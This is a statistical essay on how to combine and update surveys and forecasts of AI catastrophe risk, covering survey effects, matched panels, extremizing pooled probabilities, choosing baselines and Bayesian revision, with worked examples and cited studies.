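Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series*, built a model of this kind for a forecasting tournament. They had 2,365 forecasters and 166 yes-or-no questions about world events between September 2011 and May 2013. On average, a question stayed open for 106 days and attracted 784 people, but the typical person gave only one forecast on it. The group of people forecasting therefore changed from day to day, much as it does with AI surveys. A Kalman filter handles this easily, since on a day without forecasts it skips the update and lets the uncertainty grow.

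Their survey effect multiplies the log-odds instead of adding to them. They sorted people into five groups by self-rated expertise and gave each group a factor b, so that its forecasts average b times the right log-odds. If the right probability is 90%, a group with a factor of one half forecasts 75%. They also let the hidden log-odds grow by a fixed proportion each day, because a question with a near deadline should move towards 0% or 100% as the answer becomes clear. There is little reason to expect such a trend now for a question about 2100.

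The forecasts alone don't determine the factors, because the model predicts the same forecasts if we double every group's factor and halve the hidden log-odds. Satopää and colleagues first set one group's factor to 1, then rescaled everything to get the best scores on questions whose outcomes they knew. They tested the result by fitting the model on nine-tenths of the questions and scoring it on the rest, repeating this ten times.

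| Method | Brier score, averaged over days | Brier score, averaged over questions |
|---|---|---|
| Exponentially weighted mean of probabilities | 0.111 | 0.102 |
| Exponentially weighted log-odds rule with group factors | 0.102 | 0.090 |
| Drift model without group factors | 0.100 | 0.089 |
| Drift model with group factors and rescaling | 0.096 | 0.082 |

The full model did best, though scores varied far more between questions than between methods. This test was fairer to exponential decay than the test of kairosis, because the researchers tuned the decay rate on the training questions. The plain drift model barely beat the exponential rule in log-odds. That fits the algebra above, in which a Kalman filter with a steady supply of data becomes exponential weighting. Most of the remaining gain came from correcting the groups' bias, which required resolved questions.

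One step in their procedure would distort forecasts of AI risk. Each of the 166 questions received at least one forecast of 0% and one of 100%, which have infinite log-odds, so the researchers changed these to 1% and 99%. The exact cut-off made little difference on ordinary political questions. But the superforecasters' median for AI extinction in the 2022 Persuasion Tournament was 0.38%, so the same cut-off would change a forecast of 0% to 1%, more than twice the median.

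### How pollsters handle it

Election analysts face the same problem but have more data. Polling firms differ in how they reach people and adjust the answers, and the lasting bias that results is called a *house effect*. Simon Jackman's *Pooling the Polls over an Election Campaign* (2005) combined five series of polls from the 2004 Australian election. Some firms telephoned voters, some interviewed them face to face, and some used volunteers on the internet. Jackman's model jointly estimated each firm's house effect and the daily level of support.

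Jackman's method can separate house effects from changes in support because the firms were polling the same electorate in the same weeks. If one firm's results are repeatedly two points above the others', that is probably its house effect. If all five firms' results rise together, support has probably risen. After correcting for house effects, Jackman found little real movement over the campaign, as far as the polls could show. *State-space modelling of the Australian 2007 federal election* (2017), which replicates his approach for the next election, describes voting intention as unobserved until election day. Later election models, including one by Drew Linzer in 2013, also treat polls as noisy measurements of changing opinion.

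Comparing polls that different firms took at the same time shows only how the firms differ from each other. If every firm overstates a party's support by two points, their polls agree and the comparison doesn't reveal the error. Modellers either assume that the house effects (each firm's consistent lean) average zero, which leaves any shared bias uncorrected, or wait for the election and treat its result as an exact measurement of opinion on that day.

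Election polls can be checked against the election result, but surveys of AI risk have no such check. Whether or not a catastrophe happened, the outcome would not measure what researchers had believed. The closest equivalent would be a census of AI researchers, but only 15% of those who received an invitation to a 2023 survey answered it. There is also less data. A model of the 2019 Australian election could draw on 226 polls from six companies. Far fewer surveys of AI risk have been run since 2016, and different teams have usually asked different questions.

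These corrections are unreliable even when there are many polls. *Estimated house effects biases of pre election surveys from different pollsters* (2020) warns that estimates of pollsters' biases are very noisy and apply only to that year's campaign, since a method that works in one election may fail in another. Survey effects could also change over time in AI surveys. "High-level machine intelligence" was a remote idea to most respondents in 2016, but the same words may make respondents think of a particular product ten years later.

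### Why two surveys can't settle it

Suppose survey A finds 5% in 2023 and survey B, with different respondents and a different question, finds 10% in 2026. The gap is 0.75 in log-odds. Ignoring noise, it equals the change in opinion plus the difference between the two survey effects. This gives one equation with two unknowns, and each row below fits the results perfectly.

| Change in opinion, 2023–2026 | B's survey effect minus A's | What survey A would have found in 2026 |
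|---|---|---|
| +0.75 | 0 | 10% |
| 0 | +0.75 | 5% |
| −0.75 | +1.5 | 2.4% |

In the last row, the headline figure has doubled even though people have become much less worried. Larger samples wouldn't correct this, because they reduce only random error.

A reader can still estimate how much of the gap comes from changed opinion by assuming variances for drift and survey effects, but the result depends almost entirely on those assumptions. With the values used earlier, three years of drift have a variance of 0.06, and the difference between two survey effects has a variance of 0.98. The best guess is then that changed opinion accounts for about 6% of the gap, and that survey A would have found 5.2% in 2026.

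Some overlap between the surveys makes it possible to separate a change in opinion from the survey effect. If A's team repeats its survey in 2026 and gets 6%, then opinion has moved by 0.19 and the other 0.55 of the gap is survey effect. Running both questionnaires in the same year or asking the same people twice would also separate the two.

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI keeps most of its questions the same from one survey to the next. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in 2023 the team wrote new versions of two questions and randomly assigned respondents to the old or new version. Readers can therefore measure the effect of the new wording and still compare answers to the old wording with earlier surveys.

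The two groups of respondents are less closely matched. In 2022 the team invited a random half of the researchers who had published at two conferences, and in 2023 it invited more than three times as many people from six venues. Wherever the team checked, people who had published at the original two venues gave very similar answers to everyone else, so inviting more people probably didn't distort the comparison much. That check can't show whether similar people chose to reply in both years. In a pilot for the 2023 survey, offering $50 raised the response rate substantially, and people who answer for money may differ from people who answer because the subject worries them. The mean for an "extremely bad" outcome could therefore have fallen from 14% to 9% because researchers became less worried or because less worried researchers chose to reply.

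### Asking the same people again

A *matched panel*, in which the same people answer the same question at two or more dates, removes both problems. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) believed their matched panel, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*, was the first for AI forecasts. In 2019 they wrote to all 352 respondents of the 2016 survey. Eighty-four replied, and 49 gave usable answers that the team could match with the same people's 2016 answers. Collectively, these 49 gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2062 when asked in 2016, and by 2076 when asked in 2019.

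In the full samples, the date moved only from 2058 to 2060. The difference from the panel may be chance, since the panel's 14-year shift was not statistically significant. The wording may also have contributed. The panel got the 2016 definition again, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. People first contacted in 2019 got an easier milestone, machines that outperform the median paid human at over 90% of economically relevant tasks. An easier milestone should come sooner, so the similar date suggests that researchers as a whole may also have moved towards later dates, but that the change in wording hid the shift.

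Zhang and colleagues also asked about the long-run impact of such machines, so they could have reported a matched result on risk. But they report only the combined answers of 373 people from the panel and the new sample. The drop in the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, from 5% in 2016 to 2% in 2019, therefore combines any change in opinion with the change in respondents.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a much larger panel. It compares the answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave in summer 2025 with those they gave between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The question was how much AI will have affected society by 2040, on a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans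 at level 10.

| Group | Mean expected level, 2025 | Mean expected level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The same people answered the same question both times, so a new sample can't explain the changes in their answers. About 74% of the participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, while 15% raised it and 11% lowered it by more than a point. Most of the large moves therefore cancelled out, and some of them may be due to careless answering. The shift is easier to see in the level each person thought most likely. The share of experts who chose "technology of the century", the level of electricity, grew from 38% to 53%. The most popular choice among superforecasters changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century" in 2026.

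The question was about impact, though, not risk. A person could move from 8 to 9 because they now expect AI to cure most diseases. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the next wave, the same panel's median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. People who raised their estimate of AI's impact may therefore have raised their estimate of the danger too, but no published comparison shows it. The institute's report on the catastrophe question gives no earlier answers, so the 2026 figures can serve as the starting point if it asks again.

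### Matched answers on risk itself

The matched data on risk cover weeks or hours, not years. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* followed 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. Eleven were sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and the other eleven were concerned specialists. Over eight weeks they read, argued and looked for questions that might change their minds. The sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%.

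Some of this movement came from events outside the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. A survey of different people a few months later could not have isolated this change.

The same figures show how easily a changed sample can be mistaken for a change of opinion. Imagine a survey in which half the respondents give the sceptics' median and half give the concerned group's. If the concerned half lowers its estimate from 25% to 20%, the survey's mean falls by about 2.5 percentage points. The mean falls by about the same amount if nobody changes their mind but the concerned group's share of the sample drops from 50% to 40%.

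This small study also suggests that the drift assumed in the earlier examples may be too slow for people who follow the subject closely. The concerned group's median moved by 0.29 in log-odds. Steps of that size every eight weeks would give a drift variance of about 0.5 a year, 25 times the 0.02 used above. For surveys A and B, the best guess would then be that changed opinion explains about 60% of the gap, and that survey A would have found 7.6% in 2026 instead of 5.2%. The median of eleven people over two months is weak evidence about drift over a decade, but the comparison shows that the results depend heavily on the drift variance, which hardly anyone has measured.

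*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covers one evening at Harvard in March 2026. Of about 180 people in the audience, 89 answered the same questions before and after a talk and discussion on the danger of advanced AI. Their mean probability of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, although 61% of them chose the same range both times.

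Newcomers were the most likely to change their estimates. Among those who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Some people may have felt they ought to give a higher figure after the talk, and the speaker, Nate Soares, is one of the study's two authors. Still, the result shows that how opinion changes depends on who is in the sample. The results of a survey that reaches many newcomers could change after one persuasive book, even if specialists who know the arguments keep the same views.

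### Individual forecasters' AGI dates

To track changes over several years, we have to rely on individuals who publish forecasts repeatedly. Most of these forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. A compilation from April 2026 includes people who had given at least two dated forecasts with some indication of their uncertainty. In 2023 and 2024, most of them moved their dates for AGI earlier. During 2025, most moved them later, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Only the writer Benjamin Todd moved his date earlier that year. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised their date moved it earlier.

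The compiler, who is one of the forecasters, lists serious caveats. The forecasters define AGI differently, and sometimes one person's definition changes between forecasts. The compiler rounded the forecasts to four dates, the first covering everything up to the end of 2023. The compiler also had to guess many of the uncertainty ranges to put them on a common scale. The group is small and its members read each other's work, so their agreement in early 2026 is weaker evidence than the same number of independent revisions would be.

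Even when a comparison follows the same individuals, the question they are answering may change. Later in 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland published slightly earlier dates and said their forecasts would now assume that AI advances as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowdown. They had previously been unclear about this, and some of their team had already been assuming it. Part of any difference between their older and newer dates could therefore come from the assumption rather than from a change of opinion.

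Anyone who has only two surveys can miss these reversals. A panel that answered in 2023 and again in April 2026 would have recorded only the net change, and missed the year in which many of these forecasters thought AGI was further off. A survey in late 2025 would have reached them when their predicted dates were near their most distant, so running a survey a few months earlier or later could change the result even with the same people and the same question. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive also don't measure the risk directly. An earlier date leaves less time to prepare, which would make many people more worried, but someone can bring their date forward by five years without changing their probability of catastrophe.

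## Extremizing a pooled estimate

If two experts both say 25%, any average of their estimates is 25%, even if their combined evidence implies 10%. When nobody can list what each forecaster knew, extremizing roughly corrects for this by moving the pooled estimate closer to 0% or 100%.

The standard formula raises the pooled odds to a power d greater than 1:

new odds = (pooled odds)^d.

This multiplies the log-odds by d. With d = 1.5, a pooled probability of 80% has odds of 4, which become 4^1.5 = 8, or a probability of 89%. A pooled 20% becomes 11%, and 50% stays the same. An exponent below 1 moves the estimate towards 50%.

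### Why averages are too cautious

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) attributes the pull of pooled estimates towards 50% to random error and scattered information. To illustrate random error, suppose the right probability is 5% and two people misjudge its log-odds by 1.5 in opposite directions. Their estimates are 1.2% and 19.1%, which average 10.1%. Near 0% or 100%, estimates can err further towards 50% than away from it, so random errors pull the mean towards 50%. The median avoids this problem, and so, arguably, does averaging log-odds, which gives 5% here.

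Random error may explain part of the gap between the mean of 16.2% and the median of 5% in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Extremizing the mean with an exponent of 1.8 would lower it to the median. But this corrects the mean only if the high answers were mistakes. If some researchers really believe the risk is 50%, extremizing removes their opinion from the result.

When evidence is scattered among forecasters, those who know they are missing some of it sensibly keep their estimates closer to 50%. Taking the mean, the median or the average log-odds preserves that caution.

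Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that averaging causes trouble even when every forecaster is *calibrated*, meaning that the events they give a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, and so on for every other figure. If two calibrated forecasters ever disagree, any weighted average that uses both is miscalibrated. It is too close to the *base rate*, the frequency with which such events happen. For equal weights the proof is short:

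1. Let p and q be the two forecasts, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Whenever a calibrated forecaster says p, the event has probability p. Over many questions, the average of y × p therefore equals the average of p². The same holds for q.
2. Let m be the mean, (p + q)/2. By step 1, the average of y × m equals the average of (p² + q²)/2.
3. If m were calibrated, the average of y × m would equal the average of m². But m² = (p² + q²)/2 − (p − q)²/4, which is smaller whenever p and q differ.

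The outcomes therefore vary with m more than m does, and moving m further from the base rate would improve it. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) extends the theorem to forecasts of quantities such as economic growth. The theorem doesn't help if the forecasters are badly calibrated.

### How much the forecasters share

The right amount of extremizing depends on how much evidence the forecasters have in common. In their 2016 paper on information diversity, Satopää and colleagues model this with the partial information framework, which treats the evidence about an event as many small particles, some positive and some negative. The event happens if the total is positive. Each forecaster sees some of the particles and reports the correct probability given their sum.

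Let δ be the share of all particles that each forecaster sees, and λ the share of one forecaster's particles that any other forecaster has also seen. For N forecasters who are alike in both respects, the best pool multiplies their average by

γ√(1 − δ) / √(1 − γδ), where γ = N / (1 + (N − 1)λ).

The averaging takes place on the probit scale, which gives nearly the same results as log-odds. If each forecaster sees 5% of the evidence, the formula gives these factors:

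| Overlap between any two forecasters | Two forecasters | Ten forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.05 | 13.8 |
| Half | 1.35 | 1.86 |
| Nine-tenths | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 |

Adding forecasters justifies a much larger factor only if they bring separate evidence. This fits the experience of the Good Judgment Project, where the average forecast of a superforecaster team often needed little or no extremizing. The project put its 60 best performers into teams of twelve (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). Team members shared news articles and explained their reasons, so each forecast already reflected much of what the others knew.

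The forecasts offer some clues about overlap, because people who share evidence tend to give similar answers. Satopää and colleagues estimated δ and λ using only the forecasts of 44 superforecasters on 123 events, and the resulting pool had a better Brier score than the mean or averaged log-odds. But people also disagree because of noise. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues warn in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that one forecast per person isn't enough to separate noise from private information. The form of a question about AI risk can change answers by orders of magnitude, so a wide spread is poor evidence that respondents know different things.

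Shared information can even reverse the correction. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with loans, where all default rates are equally likely at the start. Two experts each see the outcomes of two loans, one private and one that both experts see. The first sees two defaults and puts the chance that the next loan defaults at 75%. The second sees one default and says 50%. The shared loan must have defaulted, because both of the first expert's loans did, so the second expert's private loan didn't. Together they have seen two defaults in three loans, which makes the right probability 60%. Their average is 62.5%, so it should move towards the starting point of 50%. If both had said 75%, all three loans would have defaulted, and the right probability would be 80%.

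No fixed extremizing factor suits both separate and shared evidence. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, consider a group of forecasters who either all saw the same signal or each saw a separate one. With ten forecasters, the right factor is 1 in the first case and 10 in the second. The best compromise for a reader who can't tell which case applies is about 1.8, but in either case this captures only a third of the improvement that someone with all the evidence could make over the prior.

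### Which way is outwards?

The exponent formula always moves a figure away from 50%, which is often the wrong direction. In an example from Satopää and Ungar, it rains on 20% of days in some region and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. The forecasters have found evidence for rain, so combining what they know should raise the figure, but the exponent formula lowers it.

A more general formula measures the distance from a baseline:

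new odds = baseline odds × (pooled odds / baseline odds)^d.

With a baseline of 50%, the baseline odds are 1 and this reduces to the original formula. The general version follows from Bayes' rule in the special case where N forecasters start from the same prior and find independent evidence. The combined log-odds are then the prior log-odds plus the sum of the forecasters' distances from it. That sum is N times the average distance, so the right exponent is N and the right baseline is the prior. Lichtendahl and colleagues say the plain average is flawed because it counts the prior once for each forecaster instead of only once.

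For small risks, the baseline matters more than anything else in the formula. Suppose the pooled estimate is 5% and the exponent is 1.5:

| Baseline | Extremized estimate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 3.5% |
| 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 10.7% |
| 0.38% | 16.4% |
| 0.1% | 27.6% |

The same exponent can cut the estimate to a quarter or multiply it by more than five. For a small risk, random error and scattered information also require opposite corrections. Random error pushes the mean up towards 50%, so correcting for it should lower the estimate. If the forecasters started from 1%, scattered information keeps the mean too close to 1%, so correcting for it should raise the estimate.

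Neyman and Roughgarden give the main theoretical argument for using a prior. They look for the rule with the best guaranteed performance across a wide range of ways evidence might be spread among forecasters, assuming each additional forecaster adds less than the one before. With five forecasters, plain averaging guarantees 34% of the improvement over the prior that someone with all the evidence could make, and extremizing away from a known prior guarantees 41%. The extremizing factor they recommend approaches √3, about 1.73, as the number of forecasters grows.

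Their theorem concerns estimates of quantities, such as next year's growth in GDP. Jaime Sevilla's *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (2021) applies it to log-odds, a liberty he acknowledges. Neyman told him that it isn't clear what the "prior" means when pooling probabilities, and that the extremizing factor should ultimately come from data.

### Tests on resolved questions

The 2014 study of 69 geopolitical events is the best-known evidence for extremizing. Satopää and colleagues derived a rule with one adjustable parameter, the exponent, partly to reduce the risk of overfitting. But Sevilla points out that they chose the best exponent after seeing how the questions resolved. Some exponent will improve a pool's past scores unless the pool is perfectly calibrated.

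Simon M, a critic of extremizing, made this objection after testing several rules on 847 resolved Metaculus questions. Raising the pooled odds to the power of 2.5 improved the Brier score slightly, from 0.116 to 0.115, but worsened the logarithmic score from 0.370 to 0.386. Sevilla then tried an exponent of 1.5, which beat the unextremized pool. Simon M replied that, by the site's own measure, Metaculus forecasters had been underconfident by 22% before 2020 but by only 4% since then. An exponent fitted to the whole record would mostly correct for the earlier underconfidence. When he chose the best exponent for each run of 100 questions and applied it to later ones, the results over about 200 questions were hard to distinguish from those without extremizing.

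Sevilla's later test used 899 Metaculus questions. It took the extremizing factor from Neyman and Roughgarden's theory, so the factor didn't depend on the questions' outcomes. The table gives logarithmic scores, where lower is better.

| Pool of log-odds | Equal weights | Weighted by recency |
|---|---|---|
| Not extremized | 0.410 | 0.370 |
| Best exponent in hindsight (about 1.5), away from 50% | 0.391 | 0.350 |
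| Theoretical factor, away from 50% | 0.393 | 0.351 |
| Theoretical factor, away from 36% | 0.377 | 0.340 |

The theoretical factor did about as well as the one fitted in hindsight, which partly answers the overfitting objection. Changing the baseline from 50% to 36%, the share of these questions that resolved "yes", helped further. Sevilla admits that using this share was "in a sense cheating", since nobody knew it in advance. He found some evidence that it was stable over time, so a forecaster could have estimated it from earlier questions.

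The right exponent can change even when the base rate is stable. Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, study corrections to pooled forecasts of exchange rates and US inflation. They note that a correction fitted once to the whole sample fixes the average fault, so it is wrong in any period when the fault differs from that average. The change in Metaculus forecasters' confidence after 2020 is an example. In *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts*, Sevilla recommends extremizing only if past pools from the same community were underconfident, which can't be checked for AI catastrophe because no pools on it have resolved.

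### A baseline for AI catastrophe

Metaculus can calculate a base rate from its hundreds of resolved questions. With AI catastrophe, a reader has to work out the forecasters' priors, which hardly any surveys collect. Even the Good Judgment Project didn't routinely collect them, so Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues used 50% when they tested a method that needs a prior. That was a tolerable default for questions about elections and treaties, but for human extinction it would mean that a researcher who says 5% has found strong evidence of safety.

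Humanity's long survival suggests a very low baseline instead. But if a reader sets the baseline at 0.1% and the researchers say 5%, the formula treats the difference as a large amount of evidence and returns 27.6%. Lowering the baseline raises the final estimate, which seems backwards and makes sense only if the researchers also began at 0.1% and then found evidence that raised their estimate to 5%. A researcher who began at 5%, because that seemed a reasonable guess for a powerful new technology, has reported no evidence.

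The reader's prior may also differ from the forecasters'. If the forecasters started from 1% and their pool is 5%, an exponent of 1.5 implies that their combined evidence multiplies the odds by 11.9, which raises their 1% to 10.7%. A reader who started from 0.1% and trusts that evidence should apply the same multiplier to their own odds, which gives 1.2%. The formula calculates the multiplier from one prior and applies it to the same prior, which assumes that everyone shares it, but people who disagree about AI risk often have different priors.

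A commenter on Sevilla's essay suggested taking the baseline from people who are well calibrated but know little about the subject. The superforecasters in the 2022 Persuasion Tournament are unsuitable because they had debated the question with specialists for months and still disagreed with them. Using their median of 0.38% as the baseline would treat a considered objection as ignorance. It would also turn a pooled 5% into 16.4%, so the forecasters' scepticism would raise the estimate.

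### Estimates from different years

The commenter also proposed using past estimates of the same question as the baseline. If an old forecast summarizes what everyone knew at the time, its distance from the new forecasts reflects what people have learned since. The higher the old estimate, the lower the combined figure. Suppose the estimate from an old survey was 5%, and two new groups, each with separate new evidence, both estimate 10%. Multiplying the new groups' odds and dividing by the old odds gives 19%. If the old estimate had been 8%, the result would be 12.4%.

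Satopää and Ungar found the same pattern in a simulation with five forecasters, one of whom knew only what all the others also knew. The best possible pool took each forecast's difference from the base rate, added up the differences for the other four forecasters, and subtracted three times the difference for the least informed one. Its average squared error was 0.684. A weighted average had an error of 0.789, and extremizing it only reduced that to 0.776. The extremizing exponent acts on the whole average, so it can't remove one shared component from it.

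Successive AI surveys probably resemble the high-overlap case, since most of the public evidence is common to them. With ten forecasters and nine-tenths overlap, the partial information formula gives a factor of 1.10. Using this factor as an exponent changes a pooled 5% to 3.8% if the baseline is 50%, and to 5.8% if the baseline is 1%. If the baseline is the Expert Survey's earlier median of 5%, its later median, also 5%, stays the same whatever the exponent.

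Stale answers seem to call for more extremizing, but whether it helps depends on the baseline. In the safety-technique example, averaging the log-odds of the forecaster's old 5% and new 12% gives 7.8%, which is too low because it includes the old answer. Extremizing that average with an exponent of 2 and a baseline of 5% restores the correct 12%. With a baseline of 50%, the same exponent gives 0.7%, which is much further from 12% than the original average.

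Now suppose the pool contains one answer of 5% from 2022 and two answers of 12% from 2026. If the two newer forecasters relied on the same evidence, the right figure is 12%, which requires an exponent of 1.5. If they started from 5% and found separate evidence, the right figure is 26%, which requires an exponent of 3. The three answers alone don't show which case applies. An exponent of 1.5 corrects for the stale answer but leaves out the benefit of combining any separate evidence, and an exponent of 3 counts the same evidence twice if the forecasters shared it.

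Extremizing also corrects staleness only when the old estimates lie between the baseline and the new ones. Suppose the baseline is 1%, an old survey found 20%, and reassuring news has since lowered a fully informed estimate to 5%. Averaging the two estimates in log-odds gives 10.3%, which is already too high, and extremizing with an exponent of 1.5 raises it to 28%. Giving the old survey less weight would instead move the result toward 5%.

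The Metaculus results also suggest that recency weighting and extremizing correct separate faults. Weighting by recency improved the logarithmic score by 0.040, extremizing away from 50% with a fitted exponent improved it by 0.019, and doing both improved it by 0.060, almost exactly the sum of the separate gains. The best exponent was about 1.5 with or without the recency weights. If extremizing had mainly been correcting for stale forecasts, it should have helped less once those forecasts counted for less.

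### When to pull an estimate back

An exponent below 1 is right when a pool is further from the baseline than its evidence justifies. Douven's pools of language models are a clear case, since they did worse than a constant forecast of 50%, which an exponent of zero would produce. People can be overconfident too. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues show that noise makes forecasts too extreme unless it tends to offset the real evidence, in which case they aren't extreme enough.

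An error that the whole group shares, such as the effect of a question's wording, is also a reason to moderate the estimate. Suppose the right answer typically differs from the baseline by about 1 in log-odds (a variance of 1), and the survey effect has a standard deviation of 0.7, as in the earlier examples (a variance of 0.49). The best exponent is then 1/(1 + 0.49), or about 0.67. With a baseline of 1%, a survey result of 5% becomes 3.0%.

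Selection effects are another reason to extremize only moderately. The 2026 summit attendees' median was 25%, and extremizing it away from a 1% baseline with an exponent of 1.5 gives 66%. But the median differs from the baseline partly because of who attends such a meeting, and extremizing would amplify that selection effect as if it were evidence.

Moderating a pooled estimate, like extremizing it, requires a baseline. With an exponent of 0.5, a pooled 5% rises to 18.7% if the baseline is 50% and falls to 2.3% if it is 1%. A reader who thinks the researchers are overconfident therefore still has to decide whether they are too confident that AI is safe or that it is dangerous.

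## Revising an old estimate for what has happened since

A reader at the end of 2026 can use what has happened since 2016 or 2022 to work out what an estimate from either year should be now. Age weighting uses later events, at most, as a reason to trust the old estimate less. Unlike age weighting, revising the estimate works even when there is no newer one to pool with it.

The tool is Bayes' rule in odds form:

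new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose an old survey put the risk of catastrophe at 4%, or odds of 1 to 24. A reader judges that some later news is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it would be otherwise. Multiplying the odds by this likelihood ratio of 3 gives 3 to 24, or a risk of 11.1%.

Frightening news can have a likelihood ratio close to 1. AI companies would have released better models whether or not a catastrophe was coming, so the releases alone are almost no evidence either way.

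### Finding the likelihood ratio

Like the old estimate, the ratio has to come from judgment. It helps to collect these judgments before the outcome is known, so that hindsight can't influence them. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people, mostly AI and existential-risk experts, about events that would change their estimates of the risk of AI-caused extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how much their estimate of extinction risk would change if it happened and if it didn't.

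Such answers determine the likelihood ratio. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 5%, gives some event a 25% chance, and would raise the risk to 10% if the event happened. The chance of both the event and the catastrophe is then 2.5%, half of the 5%, so the event has a 50% chance if a catastrophe is coming. If none is coming, the event's chance is 22.5/95, or 23.7%, and the ratio is about 2.1. If the event doesn't happen, the risk estimate should fall to 3.3%.

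Multiplying the ratios for several pieces of news again requires the pieces to be independent. Suppose the release of a startling model has a ratio of 2, and a rival company releases a similar model three months later. Anyone who had seen the first would expect the second, so the second adds almost nothing. A reader who ignores this can reach nearly any figure by going through old headlines. Ten alarming stories with a ratio of only 1.5 each would turn 4% into 71%. A sound revision also has to count the quiet months and reassuring results, which are easier to forget.

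### Counting the same news twice

An analyst can pool a revised old estimate with a new one, but the new one usually already reflects the same news. Suppose two groups start from 4%. In 2022, group A finds private evidence that doubles the odds and reports 7.7%. Public news that triples the odds then arrives. In 2026, group B knows the news but not A's evidence, and reports 11.1%. Someone who knew both would multiply the starting odds by 6 and get 20%.

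| What the reader does | Result |
|---|---|
| Revises A's estimate for the news and ignores B's | 20% |
| Leaves A's estimate alone, multiplies A's odds by B's and divides by the starting odds | 20% |
| Revises A's estimate, then multiplies and divides in the same way | 42.9% |
| Revises A's estimate, then averages it with B's in log-odds | 15.0% |
| Averages A's original estimate with B's in log-odds, then revises the result for the news | 23.4% |

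The 42.9% counts the news twice, once through the revision of A's estimate and once through B's estimate. Averaging the revised estimate with B's counts the news only once, but it gives A's private evidence half its proper weight, so the result is too low. Extremizing that average from the 4% baseline would restore the weight of A's evidence but overcount the news.

The 23.4% looks nearly right only because two errors offset each other. The procedure gives the news one and a half times its proper weight and A's evidence only half. If the news had a ratio of 10, the same steps would give 65% instead of the correct 45%.

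A reader who averages estimates can avoid counting the same news twice by first updating them all to the same date. For example, the 2026 expert panel finished answering on 10 June, so a reader could update a 2022 estimate for public news up to that day, average it with the panel's, and then adjust the average for later events. This assumes that the panel had taken in all the news by then, which is only roughly true.

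### Changing the weights of scenarios

*Scenario reweighting* keeps a forecaster's estimate of the risk within each scenario and changes only the probabilities of the scenarios. This is useful because forecasters can often judge what news implies about the speed of AI progress more easily than what it implies about catastrophe.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how likely an AI-related catastrophe is to kill over 10% of humanity under two scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

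| Catastrophe by | Median if progress is slow | Median if progress is rapid | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

If these were the only two possibilities and rapid progress had probability r, the total risk by 2050 would be

r × 5% + (1 − r) × 1%.

When r, the chance of rapid progress, is 20%, the total is 1.8%. If news then persuades a reader to raise r to 60%, the total rises to 3.4%. The reader doesn't have to estimate how likely the news would be if a catastrophe were coming. The total stays between 1% and 5%, however startling the news.

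An example of such news came on 10 November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded to an estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In August the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given a 50% chance that AI systems able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. Now they all expected such systems in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. A reader who trusts them should raise r, although AI that does research well falls short of the rapid scenario, which also covers physical work.

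### What the two-scenario sum leaves out

The panel also considered a moderate scenario, which probably deserves the most weight. When the panel began in 2025, its average expert predicted that 28% of members would eventually say the slow scenario best matched AI in 2030 and 23% would choose the rapid one, which leaves 49% for the moderate scenario. These are predicted shares of a vote, so they are only a rough guide to probabilities. Someone sure that AI will progress rapidly could give the same answer as someone who merely expects most of the panel to say so. Futurism's *Cloudy Forecast* describes a separate study in which 69 economists gave moderate progress an average probability of 47% and rapid progress 14%.

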